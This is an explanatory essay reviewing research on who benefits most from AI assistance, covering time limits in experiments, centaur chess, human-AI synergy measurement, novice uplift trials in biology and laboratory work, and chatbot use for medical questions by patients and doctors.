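A time limit could make AI look especially useful to novices if they work too slowly to finish without AI. It could also hide the advantage of experts who check the AI's work carefully, as the 30-minute limit may have done in Ma and colleagues' data-science study.

In the shoe tasks, the consultants had a fixed amount of time and couldn't finish early. Those without AI completed 82% of the tasks, and those with it more than 90%. People who worked faster could use the extra time only to do more or better work, so the trial was likely to show gains in quality.

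Noy and Zhang let most participants stop when they wanted, and many took much of the benefit of ChatGPT as free time. But the researchers required a fifth of the participants to spend exactly 15 minutes on each document. In that group, ChatGPT raised grades by 0.33 standard deviations, compared with 0.45 in the main results. The effect wasn't statistically significant in this smaller group, but it suggests that access to ChatGPT can raise quality even when everyone spends the same amount of time.

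Time limits affect whether people benefit from AI by producing better work or by spending less time on it, but there is little evidence that the limits determine who benefits. Weaker writers gained more in an experiment where most people could finish when they liked, and less educated people gained more in Argentina, where participants had up to an hour but took only 21 minutes on average. METR's developers had no strict limit either, and they took longer with AI.

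### Can experts gain less and still do better?

A larger gain for novices doesn't mean that they overtake experts. In Argentina, the more educated people without AI scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated ones. AI then raised the more educated group's score by 0.834 and the less educated group's by 1.242:

0.548 + 0.834 − 1.242 = 0.140

The more educated people were therefore still about 0.14 standard deviations ahead when both groups had AI, which means AI had closed about three quarters of the original gap. It may have closed the whole gap, because a remaining difference of this size could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

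Cruces and colleagues found that more educated people tended to write more structured prompts, and that many participants combined the AI's text with their own. Either could explain why the more educated people stayed ahead. After the main task, everyone answered questions about it without AI. Among those who had done the task with the assistant, less educated people scored 0.20 standard deviations lower than more educated people, so the tool had narrowed the gap in their work more than the gap in their understanding.

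Whether to compare people's gains from AI or their final scores depends on the decision. A manager with only a few AI subscriptions to hand out would want to know who gains most from one. If everyone already has a subscription and the manager is choosing someone for an important client, the final score matters more, and the person who gains less may still be the better choice.

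## Is skill with AI separate from skill in the domain?

Some people may do well with AI because they are good at using it, regardless of how much they know about the field. This is hard to test in most jobs because nobody has a precise measure of how good people are without AI. Chess has such a measure in the Elo rating, which is based on a player's past results. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how a game between them will go. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should average about 0.76 per game.

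In 2005, an online "freestyle" chess tournament was open to any combination of humans and chess programs. Grandmasters took part with powerful computers, but two American amateurs won. The former world champion Garry Kasparov later wrote that their skill at "coaching" their computers had made up for the grandmasters' better understanding of chess. However, this was only one tournament, and the amateurs may have been lucky.

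### The same players with and without engines

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, tested the idea on many more games. In 2017 they collected data on every official tournament in engine-assisted and engine-only chess. In engine-assisted chess, also called centaur chess, players can consult an engine at any point but choose the moves themselves. In engine-only chess, the engine makes all the moves, and a person selects it, adjusts its settings and prepares the databases it uses. The researchers then looked up the same people's ordinary tournament games.

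The 112 players in the sample had an average rating slightly above 1,800, and their engines averaged 3,155. Human and engine ratings aren't exactly comparable, but if they were, the average player would need more than 2,000 games against such an engine to score one point.

Krakowski and colleagues used Elo ratings to measure chess skill. To measure skill with engines, they calculated a similar score from each player's earlier results in engine-assisted or engine-only tournaments.

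| | Ordinary chess | Engine-assisted | Engine-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in the main analysis | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
| Share of games drawn | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Higher chess rating | More wins, fewer losses | Slightly fewer losses | No clear effect |
| Better record with engines | Not applicable | More wins | Fewer losses |

In ordinary chess, a rating one standard deviation higher (183 points) raised the chance of winning by about 22 percentage points. In engine-assisted chess, the same increase made no detectable difference, but a record with engines one standard deviation better raised the chance of winning by about 8 percentage points.

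The number of engine-assisted games a player had played did not predict better results, much as years in a job are a poor guide to skill without deliberate practice. But players who had used a wider variety of engines lost less often. Krakowski and colleagues also traced 12 of the 20 tournament winners. Ten of them had studied computer science, data science or software engineering. Only six of the 12 had an official chess rating, and their average of 1,994 was far below grandmaster level but above the average for the sample.

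Krakowski and colleagues conclude that skill with engines is unrelated, or even negatively related, to skill at chess. The evidence that the two are unrelated is stronger than the evidence for a negative relationship. To test the relationship directly, they compared each player with the same player at other times, to see whether people got better with engines as their own chess improved. They found no clear relationship in engine-assisted chess. In engine-only chess the relationship was negative, but it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06) and came from 84 games.

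This kind of test is weak evidence of whether grandmasters are better with engines than club players are, because someone who spends a year learning to tune engines may neglect their own chess and get worse at it. Better evidence is that ratings did little to predict who won engine-assisted games. Chess skill may still have helped a little in those games, since higher-rated players lost slightly less often and higher-rated opponents were slightly harder to beat.

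### Who entered the tournaments?

The people who enter engine-assisted tournaments are not a random sample of chess players. If grandmasters entered out of curiosity, while club players entered only if they were good with computers, the weaker chess players among the entrants would tend to be better with engines, even if chess skill and skill with engines were unrelated among chess players in general.

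Krakowski and colleagues checked whether strong players had avoided engine-assisted chess. In 2005, the average rating was 2,462 in engine-assisted games and 2,487 in ordinary ones, so strong players were not avoiding it at first. The ratings diverged in later years, which the researchers attribute to strong players leaving once their chess skill stopped helping them. The main results also held for 2005 to 2008, before the ratings had diverged much.

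These checks make it less likely that departures explain the result. But everyone in the sample had entered at least one of these tournaments, so the checks can't show how well people who never entered would have done. All the players also belonged to the international chess federation, so the study included no complete beginners.

### Is it better to know the game or the partner?

A simulation suggests why chess skill might add so little. In *Modeling the Centaur* (2025), Shoresh and Loewenstein paired two chess programs of similar strength. One, Maia, imitates human players, and the other, Leela, learned only by playing against itself. When the two disagreed about a move, a third program, the "manager", chose between their suggestions. The programs played 1,000 games as a team against another engine.

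| Who chose between the two moves | Average score per game |
|---|---|
| Nobody (Maia alone) | 0.40 |
| A very strong chess engine | 0.50 at best |
| A program trained on how the team's games turned out | 0.54 |
| A program that could simulate both teammates and the opponent | 0.80 |

The strong engine would have scored about 0.94 if it had played the games itself at its highest setting. As a manager, it improved the team, but making it much stronger at chess hardly helped further. Shoresh and Loewenstein think this is because it picked moves that would work if it played the rest of the game, but its weaker teammates had to play on. For example, a clever sacrifice is a mistake if the player who has to follow it up doesn't understand it.

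The trained manager was not given the suggested moves. It learned which teammate to rely on in which kind of position, and this helped slightly more than being an excellent chess player. It also seems to have learned some chess, because it gave more weight to pieces under attack. Knowing a partner's strengths may therefore require some knowledge of the domain. No humans took part, so the simulation shows only that the two kinds of knowledge can be separate.

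### How is a chatbot different from a chess engine?

Chess engines need much less from their users than language models do. An engine gets the complete position, so the user can't leave out an important detail or describe the problem badly. Its advice is also far better than the user's judgement in almost every position. Language models are less reliable, so the user's knowledge of the field still matters.

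Krakowski and colleagues accept that chess is an extreme case, because the engine can replace all of the human skill. They contrast it with perfume-making, where AI has taken over some of the problem-solving but perfumers still must smell the result and predict how people will feel about it. Chess is good evidence that expertise loses most of its value when a tool supplies nearly all the knowledge a task requires, but weaker evidence about tools that supply only part of that knowledge.

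### Measuring two abilities in the same person

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, examined whether skill with language models is separate from skill in the domain. They analysed data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with a randomly assigned AI model, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Both models are now well behind the best ones.

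To separate people's skill from the difficulty of the questions they happened to get, the researchers used item response theory, a method common in educational testing:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73% if their ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and to 88% if it is two units higher. Riedl and Weidmann modeled each person as having two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI. They also let each question's difficulty differ between the two conditions.

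For example, suppose a question has a difficulty of 0 for people working alone and −0.5 for people with AI. Maya's ability is 1 in both conditions. Tom's is 0 alone and 1.5 with AI.

| Invented example | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Maya | 73% | 82% |
| Tom | 50% | 88% |

Maya does better than Tom when both work alone but worse when both use AI. If such reversals never happened, one ability per person would be enough to predict everyone's answers. In the real data, the model with two abilities per person was better at predicting held-out answers than the model with one.

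The two abilities were still correlated, at 0.34 in the full sample. That would mean ability without AI accounts for only about 12% of the differences in ability with AI, but three questions are a very short test. Among people who answered six questions without AI, the correlation was 0.64, which raises the share to about 41%.

The higher figure is probably closer to the truth because it uses a better measure of what people can do alone. It is not far below 0.82, the correlation between people's abilities in two separate sessions without AI, and the margins of error of the two figures overlap. Skill with AI therefore looks partly separate from ability without it, but people who do well without AI usually also do well with it.

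AI also narrowed the differences between people. A gap in solo ability made only about half as much difference to performance when people had AI. Riedl and Weidmann report that the spread shrank by 59%, but that is the reduction in variance, which uses squared differences. The standard deviation shrank by about 35%.

### What predicted better results with AI?

Riedl and Weidmann suspected that theory of mind, the ability to infer what someone else knows and wants, makes people better at using AI. In research on human teams, it predicts who makes a good teammate. With a chatbot, it might mean realising that the model has no access to a diagram and describing the diagram, or noticing that a response is based on a misreading of the question and explaining the mistake.

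Another language model, GPT-4.1, rated each person's theory of mind by reading their messages and judging how far they took account of what the AI knew. People did not take a separate theory-of-mind test. Those with higher ratings did better with AI. The ratings did not clearly predict how well people did alone, although that estimate was too imprecise to rule out a relationship. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.22 with the part of people's skill with AI that was unrelated to their ability alone, so theory of mind explains little of that part, at least as measured here.

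The researchers also had language models rate the AI's replies. People whose messages showed more theory of mind got better replies, and the same person got better replies on questions where they showed more of it than usual. People's skill at answering questions without AI made no difference to the replies.

These ratings may partly reflect clear writing. Someone who includes all the relevant details will seem to be thinking about what the AI knows, even if they aren't. Riedl and Weidmann adjusted for message length, readability and spelling, but they accept that they can't show that theory of mind caused the better replies. Human raters also found theory of mind hard to judge and agreed with one another very little. In the same analysis, replies were better when people's messages stayed close to the wording of the original question. For a multiple-choice question, pasting in the whole question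 may be a large part of good prompting.

People benefited from using the model even on questions it usually got wrong by itself, so they weren't only copying its answers. But their skill with AI helped most on questions the model tended to get right. This suggests the skill was largely in getting the model to produce correct answers it could already give, and in recognising when to trust it.

The researchers applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed AI advice and could not ask questions about it. People with AI did worse than people without it on every question the AI got wrong. Conversation seems to give users a chance to correct mistakes they would otherwise accept, though the two experiments also differed in their tasks and AI systems.

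### Can AI skill matter more than prior knowledge?

Two other studies report that skill with AI matters and prior knowledge doesn't. Both have serious problems with how they measured these things.

For *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) recruited 179 students, mostly engineering undergraduates, to spend three days learning how large language models work. A randomly assigned group could study only with the free version of ChatGPT, while the others could use anything except language models. On the final exam, the ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the others 48%.

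"AI interaction competence" predicted how much students gained from ChatGPT. Anand and Idan define this as the ability to write precise prompts, check the answers and refine them through further questions. Students' grades and their scores on an earlier test of the subject did not clearly predict their gains. Students who began with little knowledge gained more than others, but only if their AI interaction competence was high.

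It is unclear how the researchers measured competence. They list it among the things students rated for themselves before the study, but later write that students did not rate it and that the researchers inferred it from behaviour, without explaining how. The choice of subject also makes skill with AI hard to separate from knowledge of the subject in this study. Someone who uses ChatGPT well has probably learned something about language models, and competence did correlate with scores on the first test (0.46). The final exam also tested what students had learned from ChatGPT rather than what they could do while using it.

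A smaller comparison within the study suggests that domain knowledge still mattered. Some beginners received a list of the essential topics and a recommended order for studying them. They averaged 45%, compared with 38% for beginners who had only ChatGPT, and the list seemed to help most where competence was low. Requiring an extra hour of study each day made no difference. The evidence that the list helped is weak (p was between 0.05 and 0.10), but an effect would make sense if beginners' main problem was not knowing what to ask about, because someone who knew the subject had chosen the topics for them.

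In the other study, *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems*, Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng (2026) asked 85 people to use GPT-4o to find five ways for a household to use less energy. The researchers grouped participants by how they rated their own knowledge of home energy and their own AI literacy, meaning their experience and skill with AI tools. People with high AI literacy identified about 77% of the appliances the researchers had in mind, compared with about 67% for people with low AI literacy. Knowledge of home energy made no significant difference.

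That was the only significant difference among the 20 outcomes the researchers tested (p = 0.037). By chance alone, 20 independent tests would produce at least one result that strong about half the time. Jung and colleagues also contradict themselves. They write in one passage that the less AI-literate people did better, but the scores and the conclusion show the opposite. Because GPT-4o did all the calculations on data that participants couldn't inspect directly, people who knew about energy had few ways to use their knowledge.

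### Did these studies include enough experts?

A study can't show how much expertise matters if everyone in it is about equally expert, a problem statisticians call range restriction. The imagined music school where everyone practised 20 hours a week was an extreme case. More often, a narrow range weakens a correlation without removing it.

Suppose each extra point on a test of domain knowledge adds 0.3 points to a person's score with AI. Suppose also that the combined effect of everything else, including skill with AI, is unrelated to domain knowledge and has a standard deviation of 8 points. The table compares a sample ranging from beginners to experts with a sample of students on similar courses.

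| Invented figures | Beginners to experts | Students only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of knowledge | 20 | 5 |
| Spread in AI-assisted scores due to knowledge | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 |
| Spread due to everything else | 8 | 8 |
| Total spread | √(6² + 8²) = 10 | √(1.5² + 8²) ≈ 8.1 |
| Correlation of knowledge with AI-assisted score | 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60 | 1.5 ÷ 8.1 ≈ 0.18 |

In both samples, each point of knowledge adds 0.3 points to the score with AI, so an expert who knows 60 points more than a beginner would score 18 points higher. But knowledge explains only about 3% of the differences in scores in the student sample, compared with 36% in the wider one. A study of 85 such students would need a correlation of about 0.21 for statistical significance, which is higher than the true correlation, so it would miss the effect more often than not. Researchers might then conclude that knowledge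 doesn't matter and that skill with AI does.

This objection applies most strongly to the students and the household energy task. Anand and Idan counted anyone who got at least 8 of 15 questions right on the first test as "advanced". Jung and colleagues split people at the median of their self-ratings, so someone with no training in energy could count as having high domain knowledge.

A narrow range of skill is less of a concern in the chess study, because differences in rating strongly predicted the same players' results in ordinary chess. Most of that effect disappeared when the players had engines, and a narrow range of ratings can't explain why. The 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions also varied a lot in what they could do alone, but few of them are likely to have been experts in physics, so the result may not hold for physicists.

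Range restriction can also hide the value of skill with AI. Engine strength made no detectable difference in Krakowski and colleagues' data, but the best engines were free or cost about $60, so most players could use one about as good as their opponents'. In Eisenmann and colleagues' experiment, professional artists beat laypeople while prior experience with AI made no reliable difference, but most participants had only modest experience with AI. Researchers may disagree about which skill matters more partly because they recruited different kinds of people. A better study would recruit both beginners and proven experts in the domain, include people with low and high skill with AI in each group, and test both skills directly.

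### What happens when models outgrow their users?

Riedl and Weidmann expect skill with AI to become more valuable as models improve, because that skill helped most on questions the model could answer. That may be true while users still have to work to get the answer from the model. Chess suggests that it stops being true once the tool is far enough ahead of its users.

In a 2017 freestyle tournament, an engine playing alone came first, and the best team of a human and an engine came third. Similarly, when Shoresh and Loewenstein paired the human-like program with much stronger partners, neither the expert manager nor the trained one did better than the stronger partner alone at the largest gaps in strength. A manager that could simulate the rest of the game still found positions where the weaker partner had the better move, but these were rare and the other two managers couldn't identify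 them. A human player paired with a much stronger engine would usually do best to accept the engine's move.

Mathematical research may be moving in the same direction. On November 23, 2026, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper on minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of connections that links every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to connect a group of towns. The paper gives a method that finds one without random choices, in time proportional to the number of possible connections. Researchers had known since the 1990s how to do this using random choices, but doing it without them had been an open problem for decades.

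Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the result.

This is one team's account of one success, and nobody gave the same problem to laypeople. But if the humans contributed so little to the ideas, neither their knowledge of algorithms nor any skill at prompting can have mattered much at that stage. Their expertise mattered afterwards, in checking the proof. A layperson might have obtained the same proof from the same model without being able to tell whether it was correct.

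## Can novices with AI match unaided experts?

Novices with AI have outscored unaided experts on some difficult biology tests, but AI has helped them much less with laboratory work. Researchers have focused on biology because an AI model that gives untrained people expert knowledge could help a few of them do serious harm. Two large studies published in February 2026 tested how well novices perform with AI, one on computer-based problems and the other in a laboratory. Neither gave AI to experts, so they don't show whether expertise still makes people better at using it.

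### Fifty-seven novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of hard biology problems to novices, defined as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Novices without AI could search the internet, with AI summaries switched off. Novices with AI could also use several of the best models of early to mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

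Ten of the 57 novices worked through the multiple-choice and written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Most of the ten had backgrounds outside science, with degrees in subjects such as English, film and communications. Because the same people produced both sets of scores, any advantage with AI can't be due to abler people having been given it.

The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They did the longer coding tasks, usually one each, and the researchers randomly chose who could use AI. This comparison is between different people, with only about 15 on each task, so a few strong programmers in one group could change the result.

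AI helped on seven of the eight sets of problems. The exception was a long design task, on which novices averaged 58% without AI and 53% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Everyone on that task had the research paper it was based on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage, because nobody had to find the crucial source. This is only one task, but the result fits the prediction that AI helps novices mainly by supplying knowledge they lack.

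### How much more accurate did AI make them?

Zhang and colleagues write that novices with AI were 4.16 times "more accurate" than novices without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The 4.16 is really an odds ratio, which is not a ratio of accuracies. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong:

odds = accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy)

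In the adjusted results, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Novices with AI were therefore about three and a half times as accurate as those without it, but they still got more than four in five answers wrong. These figures are consistent with the odds ratio of 4.16. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.053, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, or an accuracy of 0.219 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 18%.

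The two ratios are close here only because the novices started so low. The table shows what the same odds ratio would mean for people who started higher.

| Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI, if the odds ratio is 4.16 | Ratio of the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 3.6 |
| 25% | 58% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 81% | 1.6 |
| 80% | 94% | 1.2 |

Statisticians like odds ratios because they never imply an accuracy above 100%. But reading an odds ratio of 4.16 as "four times as accurate" overstates the effect, and the error grows as the starting accuracy rises.

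### Did the novices really beat the experts?

Zhang and colleagues had scores from experts without AI on four of the eight problem sets. Novices with AI scored higher than the experts on three of the four. The table gives results for three of these four sets, including the one on which the experts scored higher.

| Test | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 22.2% |
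| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 32.5% |

AI made a big difference to the novices. Without it, they scored 5.1% on the virology test and 10.4% on the pathogen test.

Strict marking helps explain why the experts scored so low. Each question listed between four and ten statements, and people had to pick all the true ones and no false ones. If every question had five statements and an expert judged each one correctly 74% of the time, the expert would get all five right on only 0.74⁵ ≈ 22% of the questions. On the same assumptions, a score of 27.7% means judging each statement correctly about 77% of the time. The novices' lead on the virology test may therefore reflect a small difference in how often they judged a statement correctly.

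The experts also had much less time, with 15 to 30 minutes per question compared with up to an hour and a half for the novices. The experts could use any resource except AI and their colleagues. Scores for novices without AI hardly rose as they kept working, while scores for novices with AI kept improving on most of the tests. Experts might have made good use of an extra hour because they would have known what to look up.

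Some of the novices had worked on testing language models or writing prompts, and Zhang and colleagues describe some as expert red teamers, people who probe AI systems for dangerous behaviour. If skill with AI is partly separate from skill in the domain, as Riedl and Weidmann's results suggest, these people may have got more out of the models than most laypeople would.

The novices' leads could also be due to chance. The virology test had 60 questions with about two participants on each, so novices with AI probably gave around 60 answers. A score of 27.7% on 60 answers has a standard error of nearly 6 points, about the size of the novices' lead over the experts. The other two tests had 40 questions each, and the novices' leads of 10 and 7 points are not much larger than their standard errors. All these answers came from ten people, which adds to the uncertainty.

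On these tests, novices with AI and plenty of time did roughly as well as experts with no AI and little time. That is remarkable for people with degrees in English and film, but it doesn't support the broader claim that novices with AI beat experts.

### Would the models have done better alone?

Models working alone often scored higher than novices with AI. On the molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49.2%, almost twice as much as novices with AI. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the model scored 60.5% and novices with AI scored 42.2%. On the pathogen test, novices with AI scored about the same as the average model (41.3% against 41.1%). People using AI for medical questions can also score lower than the model alone.

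Zhang and colleagues think many novices relied on the models too little. About 83% of the people with AI tried to check its output, and about half were unsure what to make of different models' answers. Those who deferred to the AI more tended to score higher. Overruling a model only helps people who are right more often than the model when the two disagree, which was seldom true of novices who could answer 5% or 10% of the questions alone.

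Novices with AI did outscore the best model alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions from many fields, by 27.8% to 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that conversation with a model helps most on open-ended questions. But the evidence is thin, because the data cover only 18 questions and the researchers stopped collecting early after some participants found the questions online. The novices could also search the web and compare several models, so their lead may come more from those tools than from their own knowledge.

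AI made the novices more accurate and more confident, and they remained overconfident. When novices said they were 100% sure of an answer, those with AI scored about 45% on average, compared with about 35% for those without it. Novices with AI may therefore have little idea which of their answers are expert-level.

### What happened in a real laboratory?

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested 153 people with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant kinds of laboratory work. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The trial consisted of 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. The researchers told them what to achieve, but participants had to find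 their own methods and choose their own materials.

Everyone in the trial got four hours of training in how to use AI before learning which group they were in. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

The novices in this study were new to laboratory work, but many knew more biology than the English and film graduates in Zhang and colleagues' study. Half came from the biological sciences, and most were undergraduates.

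The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second, called the risk ratio, was 0.79. Its 95% confidence interval was 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the completion rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

The interval is wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The median forecaster in a companion study expected 12% and 27%, according to *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*, a commentary on the trial. Because the actual rates were much lower, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Active Site, which ran the trial, points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that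 one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

Still, AI probably helped much less with the whole sequence in the trial than with the written problems, though it may have helped somewhat. If AI had improved the odds of finishing as much as it improved the odds of a correct answer in the computer study, the completion rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 23%, or roughly 17 of the 77 people with AI, but only four finished. A rate of 23% would be about three and a half times the rate without AI, well above the top of the confidence interval.

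### Signs of progress

People with AI did slightly better on some smaller measures. They succeeded more often at four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it (p = 0.059). They also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the success rates were 80% with AI and 63% without it (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, meaning they tested only whether AI helped and not whether it did harm, so these p-values are roughly half what the usual two-sided test would give.

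The researchers also broke four of the tasks into smaller steps. For 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of people reached the step with AI than without it. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step in a task has already passed the earlier ones. A group that does better on the early steps will therefore tend to be ahead at every later step.

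After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6, and put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%. I think nothing in the trial contradicts a modest benefit, but these analyses were mostly exploratory, and a larger trial would have to confirm them.

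The participants were not very impressed with AI. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Votes for AI were split among several models, so this doesn't mean YouTube was more useful than all of them together. But between weeks two and eight, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

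Participants with AI sent it an average of 23 prompts a day, but those who used it more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. About 40% never uploaded a photo. Neither earlier experience with biology nor with AI clearly changed how much AI helped with that task. This is weak evidence about expertise because the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of lab experience, another case of range restriction.

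### Hands-on skill or bad advice?

One explanation for the gap between the two studies is tacit knowledge, know-how that people find hard to put into words. A baker who can feel when dough is ready has tacit knowledge that a beginner with the same recipe lacks. The philosopher Michael Polanyi coined the term. In *The Making of a Biosafety Officer* (*Issues in Science and Technology*), a biosafety professional uses it for skills picked up "here and there" over nearly three decades.

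Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that delicate laboratory work depends on muscle memory and sense memory, which people learn from a mentor at the bench. A written test can measure whether someone knows what to do when an experiment fails, but not whether they have steady hands or would have noticed the failure. Experts also write the test questions, which therefore already contain the relevant details in technical language. A novice in a laboratory has to notice those details and describe them before an AI model can help.

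People can learn some tacit knowledge without a mentor. Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communication technology has partly eroded the barriers to learning it. The popularity of YouTube is consistent with this, since a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, although Hong and colleagues had expected this to be hard for novices because it relies on tacit skills.

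A later analysis suggests that the AI models were part of the problem. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one task, which began with choices people could make entirely at a computer. Sixty people requested materials, and the original analysis judged that 56 of them had requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, so most people seemed to have failed at the lab work.

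But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 33 people chose the right materials, and only 29 of those also chose a method that could work. The success rate among people with a workable plan was 12 out of 29 (41%), compared with 12 out of 56 (21%) for the whole group. The models had often given incorrect advice about these choices.

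The 41% may be too high for everyone else, because people who planned well may also have been more careful at the bench. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 still failed, so a lack of hands-on skill or time was probably an obstacle too. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and handle badly written prompts better than the 2025 models did. A repeat of the trial with current models could well show a larger benefit.

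Expertise might have mattered most in catching the bad advice. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. A trained biologist would plausibly have been more likely to notice that the materials were wrong before spending days on them, but the trial had no trained biologists for comparison.

Test designers are trying to get closer to real laboratory work. In November 2026, *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced OpenAI's test of 100 routine tasks. The test uses raw experimental data because OpenAI thinks the tidy charts and images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday work. But it measures how well AI agents interpret evidence, not how well anyone carries out an experiment.

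### What happens when experts get AI?

The two studies cover novices with and without AI, and the computer study adds experts without it. Finding out whether expertise improves people's use of AI also requires testing experts with AI on the same problems under the same conditions. Given what Zhang and colleagues found, experts with AI might have scored 60% on the virology test, which would mean that expertise still matters a great deal, or about 28%, like the novices, which would mean that it hardly matters on that test.

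*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites an older OpenAI trial that included both experts and novices. Fifty biologists with PhDs and 50 students worked on biological questions, using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is now very old, so this is only weak evidence that experts gained more.

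Developers have since tested newer models with trained biologists. In its April 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a trial on planning virology work. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the results, average scores ranged from 0.27 for people without AI to 0.68 in the best condition. People using Mythos Preview still made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. AI evidently helped these participants plan, but no novices did the same task, so we can't tell from this trial how much the participants' training contributed.

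No published trial appears to have given experts AI for practical lab work. There is some survey-style evidence that lab work limits how much AI helps professionals, as well as novices. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the lab.

Experts in neighbouring fields may gain more from AI than complete novices or specialists in the task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that they may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, much as IG's marketing specialists did when they wrote articles. These experts already have some of the hands-on skill and judgement that a novice lacks, and AI can supply the facts they don't know.

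Experts are harder to study than novices because they differ so much from one another. A researcher three years past a PhD and a professor with 20 years in virology are both experts, and a small trial might easily put more of the professors in one group. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* proposes a crossover design, in which each expert would do one task with the internet alone and a similar task with AI, and half of them would start with AI. Researchers would then compare each expert's two results, so differences between experts would matter much less.

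That design would measure how much experts gain from AI. Adding novices who do the same pairs of tasks would also show whether experts get better results with AI than novices do, and by how much. People who start with AI may still learn something from it that helps them on the task without it, which would make AI look less useful than it is.

Such trials are slow and expensive. The laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and AI models change faster than that. By September 2026, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help people with a basic technical background but could not replace rare expert talent (*System Card*, 2026). In MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, outside reviewers encouraged the company to scale up its human-run evaluations.

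## Do doctors use a chatbot better than patients do?

Doctors with a chatbot probably reach better medical conclusions than patients with one, if only because they know more medicine. It is less clear that they are better at using the chatbot, because researchers have tested the two groups in separate trials, with different cases and different models. Wherever these trials tested the model alone, it did better than the people using it, as it often did in the biology studies. Members of the public often left out details the model needed, while doctors often didn't use the good advice they got.

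### Members of the public with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford gave almost 1,300 volunteers medical scenarios covering ten conditions. The volunteers had to say what they thought was wrong and what the person should do, such as calling a doctor or going to urgent care. The researchers randomly chose who would use a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) and who would use some other method, usually a search engine.

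Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that when researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified the condition 95% of the time and the right action 56% of the time. People using the same models identified the condition less than 35% of the time and the right action about 44% of the time. People using search engines identified the condition more than 40% of the time, so people did slightly worse with chatbots than with the search engines they would have used anyway.

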